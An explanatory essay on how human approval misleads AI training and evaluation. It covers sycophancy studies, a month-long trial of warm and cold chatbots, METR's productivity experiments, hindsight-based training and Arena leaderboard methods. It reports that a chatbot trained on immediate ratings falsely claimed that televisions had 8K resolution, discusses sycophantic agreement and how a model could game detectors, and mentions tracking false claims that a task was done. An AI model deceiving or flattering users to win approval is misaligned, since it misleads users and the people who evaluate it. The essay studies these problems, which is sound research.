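How harmful this is depends on who was right. The imagined conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong, so by that standard, participants who felt more in the right were mistaken. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The study also had no neutral model because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves.

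The researchers measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether anyone made up with a friend. But people do seem to act on AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

Many people prefer a model that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which model they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging model tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In another part of the research, people assigned to a sycophantic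 model became less satisfied with their real social interactions than a comparison group.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A single conversation can't show whether people stay satisfied. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

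The researchers made five versions of one model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal calculations or subtracting it from them. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and seemed to take a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Participants didn't choose their version. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Measure | Difference (warm minus cold) |
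|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

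As with multifocal contact lenses, people's first reaction to the warm versions was too favourable. The warm versions became less engaging with use, and people gradually came to like the cold ones more. A developer who collected preferences only after the first conversation would have overestimated the value of warmth almost threefold.

Waiting longer to ask might not solve the problem. Over the month, people grew sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, even as they felt less understood. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. A company that measured long-term satisfaction by return visits would count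 these people as satisfied.

The warmth had no detectable health benefit over the month. The estimate for emotional health is fairly precise (±0.05 standard deviations), so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely. A few vulnerable people could still have been harmed without noticeably changing the average.

Participants assigned to discuss emotional subjects initially liked the chatbot more than those assigned to discuss politics, but ended the month in marginally worse emotional health. Compared with another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the emotional-conversation group was no worse off, while the politics group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations took up time without helping, although they did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and month-long studies.

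### Developers who felt faster

People can overestimate an AI tool's benefit even when it doesn't flatter them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks from their own projects, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

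For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, that means the developers took about 119 minutes with it and believed they had taken about 80. They had no direct way to notice the mistake, because they did each task only once. An optometry patient sees both views before choosing, but a developer who has finished a task with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's next experiment, run after the tools had improved a great deal. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although neither result rules out a slowdown. The true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR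 concluded that the experiment was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

By November 2026, METR had evidence of much larger gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people working with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. So developers who say AI makes them faster are now probably right.

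It is harder to find out by asking people how much faster AI makes them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people use AI to finish many tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building a polished dashboard that their project hardly needs. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and judged both claims overstated.

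### Judging advice after the consequences

People who rate advice before acting on it have to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice can distort that prediction. A chatbot that exaggerates a product's features makes the customer more optimistic, which improves the rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate by collecting the rating later.

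In their method, a simulated customer reads the advice and decides what to buy. A model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the right resolution, and the evaluator sees that outcome before comparing pieces of advice. This simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating can't improve the result.

The researchers tested this in an imaginary shop with three products in each category. The chatbot had a list of their features, which the customer could learn only by asking. The researchers scored each customer's true benefit as follows:

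- −1 for buying a product that lacked the feature they needed
- 0 for buying nothing
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, if the product was suitable

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

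The researchers then tested the two kinds of training with 200 people. They rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
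| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who asked customers only at the end of the conversation would have thought the chatbots equally good.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The average score on a set of tests for made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training with hindsight, and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. A measure of sycophancy changed much less, falling from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and rising to 0.700 with immediate ratings.

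This is good evidence that the timing of a question can matter, but a shop is an easy case. The researchers knew which products were suitable, and the customers found out within minutes. Someone who changes career on a chatbot's advice may not know for years whether the advice was good, and may never know how the old job would have turned out. A sensible decision can also end badly through bad luck. Liang and colleagues also used an AI model in place of human evaluators during training, so they tested the resulting chatbots on people but didn't test collecting hindsight judgements from people for training.

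### What approval gets right

Approval still provides some evidence of whether an answer helps. Shapira and colleagues' reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, and OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the warm chatbots more engaging but not more helpful, so people can distinguish the two when researchers ask about each.

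People don't always want the most flattering answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective AI, an ordinary one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. The ordinary version had the highest average satisfaction, 4.41 out of 5, and the highest trust. The objective version scored lower than the ordinary one on both, with 3.76 for satisfaction, so people somewhat disliked bluntness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth.

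Liang and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers can learn more about whether a chatbot helps people from approval that played no part in its training. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight, customers who gave a higher first rating also tended to have a higher true benefit. When it was trained on immediate ratings, there was no significant relationship between the two. Customers used the same rating scale for both chatbots, but the second had learned to raise the rating without helping them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

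Some benefits are also subjective. A letter of condolence succeeds if it comforts the person who receives it. A slower tool might still be worth using if it makes work less tiring. One developer in METR's later experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Timing the work would not measure that benefit, just as a speech test does not measure the comfort of a hearing aid.

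Ignoring what people say they want is also risky, because someone else then has to decide what is good for them. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the annotators' bias and keep agreement at 10%. Such a penalty is reasonable for a quiz question, but on a disputed political or moral question the developer would have to decide which beliefs are false. The penalty also needs software that recognises agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the software's mistakes, for example by implying support without stating it.

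Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty, since their standard for bad behaviour came largely from Reddit users and their participants were all in the United States. A chatbot trained to match those judgements could impose American norms on someone whose family sees the same argument differently. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI likewise said that no single default could suit 500 million people.

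Asking users again later avoids part of this problem, because they still judge the advice by their own standards. In Liang and colleagues' shop, customers lowered their own ratings once they knew what they had bought.

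## What the clinics' safeguards would change in AI training and evaluation

Asking users again once they have seen the consequences is much like calling a patient back after two weeks. Most of the other safeguards that clinics and hearing-aid researchers use also have some equivalent in AI, though it is often weaker.

| Safeguard | Closest practice in AI | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
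| Objective starting point | Writing criteria and code checks before training | Tested: models improved |
| Small steps around the current best | Penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour | In common use, but people don't judge each step |
| "No difference" answer | A tie button | Tested: small benefits |
| Null pairs | Ranking two copies of the same model | Tried on a leaderboard; only an idea for annotators |
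| Repeated pairs | Asking annotators the same question later | Tested on ten people; routine use only proposed |
| Reversed order | Random placement, or judging both orders | In use: Arena found a bias and corrected for it |
| Independent performance check | Checking facts as well as counting votes | Tested: most top models lost points |
| Trial in daily life | Trials lasting weeks, and rankings based on real tasks | Tested, mostly over short periods |
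| Record of returned devices | Thumbs-down, retries and logged failures | In use; tracing their causes is only an idea |

### Starting points and step sizes

An optometrist begins with an instrument's reading, which doesn't depend on the patient's opinions. A developer can do something similar by deciding what a good answer must contain before any answers exist. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* describes a system in which one AI model writes a weighted list of criteria for each request and another turns strict requirements, such as a word limit, into small programs. A third model marks each answer against the criteria and gives it an overall score. Suppose an answer meets 80% of the criteria, passes one of two programs and gets nine out of ten overall. If these three results count equally, its reward is the average of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.73.

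Four models trained this way gained an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five tests of writing and following instructions. The researchers compared them only with the same models before training, so these gains don't show whether human preferences would have worked as well. On two tests of picking the better answer, the best version of the reward scored about the same as a leading reward model (85.1 against 84.1 on one, 91.1 against 92.8 on the other). Only the programs are objective in the way a retinoscope is, because the other two scores are an AI model's judgements.

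Optometrists also change the lens in small steps and ask the patient after each one. Preference-based training usually penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, but a reward model judges the steps, and people may see only the final model. An optometrist rechecks the sphere after changing the cylinder, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

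### Ties and null pairs

Allowing ties has shown small benefits in AI. Tang and colleagues, for example, got slightly better predictions by leaving draws out of the ratings. Ties also show how many comparisons contain little preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 usable judgements (18%) were ties. The researchers tested their model only on the 291 pairs where someone called one answer "much better", because people repeated their "slightly better" choices so unreliably in a retest. That is a sensible use of the retest, but it excludes nearly two-thirds of the judgements, including the close calls that a developer may most want to predict.

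Ghafouri and colleagues point out that, in survey research, adding an "I don't know" option to a question can dramatically change the distribution of answers. An annotation form without this option may therefore shift the measured preferences as well as make them noisier.

Null pairs are harder to arrange for text than for sound, because an annotator would notice that two paragraphs are identical, while a listener can hear the same sentence twice without knowing whether the gain has changed. A developer could instead show two answers that one model wrote separately to the same request. One answer might be better than the other, but over many pairs neither copy of the model should be preferred more often. Nobody seems to have published such a test of annotators.

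Arena has collected a few of these pairs by accident, when it briefly ran one model through two connections and paired it with itself. It has filtered them out since October 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These pairs are useless for ranking models, but they could show how often voters pick a winner when the models are identical, and whether voters favour one side of the screen.

### What a retest costs

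Repeated pairs are simple to add, but a useful retest needs many more of them than researchers have collected so far. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 68% agreement on 75 pairs, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the margin is about 11 percentage points. Solving for *n* gives the number of pairs needed for a smaller one:

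n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

A margin of 5 points needs about 335 pairs, and a margin of 3 points about 930. If a comparison takes two minutes and annotators earn $14 an hour, the rate in that study, 930 repeats take 31 hours and cost about $430. The formula used earlier gives an upper limit on a reward model's accuracy. Increasing the number of pairs from 75 to 930 would narrow the estimate of that limit from 69–88% to 77–82%.

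These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent, which they aren't if one person answers several. In that case, the required number of pairs is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of pairs per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results on different pairs. If *r* is 0.1 and each person repeats five pairs, the developer needs about 1,300 pairs from 260 people. Asking the original ten people more questions would hardly help. Even with unlimited questions, their answers would give no more information than 100 independent pairs, and the margin would stay above 9 points.

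Ghafouri and colleagues have so far only proposed building such checks into preference datasets, by repeating items in a later session, asking equivalent items in different words and using random order. Developers would then exclude or downweight answers that show no real opinion, interpret unstable ones cautiously and rewrite questions that confuse people.

### Order and familiarity

Random placement is already common, and some researchers have AI judges compare each pair in both orders. Arena has gone further by correcting for a bias it found. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that people voting in these comparisons favoured the model on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation.

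Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry equation for each bias, much like the order effect *g* described earlier. The company effect may arise because a reply fits better into a conversation that a similar model began. If so, the preference is real but depends on what came before, as a hearing-aid wearer's preference may depend on the aid they have been wearing. Arena's announcement doesn't give the size of either effect.

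Arena also discards skipped votes in these comparisons, so every vote it counts has a winner. Unlike an optometrist, a leaderboard doesn't need the answer "the same" as a signal to stop, but discarding skips loses a record of how often people couldn't choose.

### Daily use and complaints

The AI studies closest to the clinics' field trials are those already described, such as the four weeks of conversations with warm and cold chatbots. A newer approach collects results from ordinary work. In June 2026, Arena opened a separate ranking for AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. The ranking uses signals including task success, users' comments and recovery from errors, rather than paired votes. Arena randomly assigns components of the agent, such as the model, so a difference in average results is good evidence that the component caused it.

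This is a randomised trial, but it covers only single work sessions, so it doesn't show whether anyone was better off a month later. Its results also depend on how Arena defines success. Until September 2026, Arena's score for responding to correction counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

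OpenAI also records complaints, as thumbs-down ratings, and Arena counts retries and signs of disapproval. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Beesley and colleagues' reviewers made better use of returned glasses than these systems make of complaints, because they read each patient's records and judged what had gone wrong. A developer could similarly trace a common complaint back to the training comparisons that encouraged the behaviour. This is only an idea so far, and like the glasses study, it would miss people who give up without complaining.

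### How votes become a leaderboard score

Public leaderboards are a good place to apply these safeguards, because outsiders can see the scores and many of the rules. On Arena, a simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. It then stretches the values onto a scale like the one chess players use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

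This is the same equation as before with different units. One point of value becomes about 174 points of score.

In the November 2026 table from IT之家, the leader has 1,527 points, the tenth model 1,501 and the thirtieth 1,482. By the formula, the leader should win about 54% of votes against the tenth model and 56% against the thirtieth, counting a tie as half a win. The models in places seven to ten are within two points of one another, so their order means almost nothing. The leader's score has a margin of error of 10 points either way after 4,262 votes, compared with 3 points after 84,188 votes for Claude Opus 4.6, in eighth place.

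### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from what was then Chatbot Arena. They mainly objected that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

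Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually one whose votes happened to favor it. The table shows the average inflation for identical copies when each score has a standard error of 5 points, roughly that of the November 2026 leader's score.

| Copies tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
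| 2 | 3 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, in effect a null pair, without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. It was right about the noise, since the printed margins imply that chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But a company can still benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher score.

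The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 from testing twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulated spread in quality was arbitrary, and estimated an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the table. Arena also said that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. This is correct, because if a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high, 3,000 new votes should roughly halve the error.

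Arena's figure of 11 points is the more believable estimate of the effect of luck alone, but 11 points still matters on a crowded leaderboard. In November 2026, it would have moved the tenth-ranked model to fourth place.

Versions that really differ raise another problem. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is probably not just noise. Arena thinks it is good if its votes help a company find its best model. That is reasonable if the winning version is also better for users. But in an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta had not made clear that its high-profile Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly available version to the site.

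Companies can also train on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to votes on Arena itself. The gain still resembles that of a patient who reads further down an eye chart after memorizing the letters.

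One of the disputes was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of about 9% for open models' share of the data and said the share was 40.9%. The 9% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues list another 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training data or methods may not be, for a total of nearly 39%.

Both sides had something to gain. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters models on the site. Arena has since become a large business, and says its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's rules of April 2026, shows that it has adopted some of the critics' recommendations.

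| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Private results go only to the company |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Any company may test several, if Arena has capacity |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No matching rule |
| Show most often the pairs whose ranking is least certain | Mostly equal chances, with more for new and leading models; weighting corrects the scores |
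| Disclose which models have gone | A public list |

Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the label once enough new votes come in. This corrects for luck in the early votes, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the version that suits Arena's voters best.

### Correcting for length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly laid out. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, tried to separate the effects of length and layout from quality by adding length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry equation. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the equation attributes part of a wordy model's success to length and lowers that model's score.

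The correction changed the ranking noticeably. Arena reports that two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A later version, which Arena calls "Sentiment Control", also counts emoji and measures how positive the answer sounds. Other leaderboards also account for style, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

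In late August 2025, Arena made scores without the style correction the default for its ranking of search tools, about three weeks after launching it, because style seemed to work differently there. The correction can also remove a real advantage, since a longer answer may win because it is more complete. It adjusts only for the listed features, so a model could still gain votes through a confident tone.

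### Checking the facts behind the votes

If an optometrist suspects that a patient likes a lens only because it darkens the letters, they ask the patient to read the chart. Arena added a similar check in July 2026. Its software takes a random sample of comparisons, extracts the factual claims from each answer and has AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins a second, factual comparison. Arena fits one score to both kinds of result, weighting the votes 75% and the factual comparisons 25%.

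A popular model can stay ahead on the combined score despite poor factual results. If it gets 60% of the votes against another model, it falls behind only if it loses more than 80% of the factual comparisons. If it gets 53% of the votes, losing 60% of the factual comparisons is enough. The factual check therefore matters most near the top of the table, where the votes barely separate the models.

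Arena checked more than 2 million claims and found only a weak positive relationship between votes and accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models tended to rise or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or stay level. This is some of the best evidence that an independent check in AI adds information beyond the votes, because the check used the same conversations that people voted on.

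Still, the combined ranking is optional, and most visitors probably see the ordinary one. Because the claims are averaged, an answer with one trivial true statement can beat an answer with twenty useful ones and one mistake, although the votes are supposed to make up for that. The AI fact-checkers can also be wrong, and a developer who trained a model to satisfy them would make the check less independent.

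Before counting votes, Arena now removes repeated requests, attempts to make a model reveal its name, and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. Its rankings can differ considerably. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh for text but led the agent ranking with an estimated improvement of 27.4%, against 19.1% for the next model. IT之家 advises against comparing scores across rankings, which measure different kinds of work. But the difference gives someone choosing a model a reason to look at the ranking closest to their own use.

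### Where the comparison breaks down

In 2017, Baltz and colleagues described the "Optometrist Algorithm", a method inspired by the eye examination, which they used to tune an experimental fusion machine. No single number captured both the quality of the plasma and the limits of the equipment, so the algorithm made random changes to the settings and an expert chose the better of two results. This led to an unexpected way of running the machine that cut the rate of energy loss by more than half.

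These experts were much like the optometrist and the patient combined, because they were judging their own experiment, had measurements in front of them and could run it again. Annotators often have none of these advantages.

Annotators also choose for other people. An optometrist who averaged the prescriptions of two patients, one needing +2.00 D and the other −2.00 D, would give both plain glass. Pooling preferences about AI answers can fail in the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models averaged only 58.8% accuracy at predicting people's strong preferences about answers to their own questions, even when given the person's details. A model trained on such personal choices reached 72.8%. The existing models chose the answer that used personal information much more often than the people did. None of the safeguards for individual answers would fix this, because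 each annotator's choices may already be reliable.

Contested questions may also have no best answer, whereas most eyes have one best focus. Two people who disagree about abortion may each give the same answer again next month, even if the options are reordered and the question is reworded. More comparisons would measure their disagreement more precisely, but wouldn't settle whether a developer should present both views, adapt to each user or follow a fixed rule. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly distinguish people who disagree from people who have no opinion, since methods for respecting different views make sense only for the first group.

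Finally, annotators may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. Arena's text answers contained five checkable claims on average, and about 87% of all claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one error. Few voters will look up five facts before voting, and Arena argues that AI models are increasingly better than people at checking them. The optometrist's letter test works because the examiner knows which letters are on the chart. A developer can test annotators with questions whose answers are known, but good results on those questions are weak evidence of how well annotators judge answers that nobody on the team can check.
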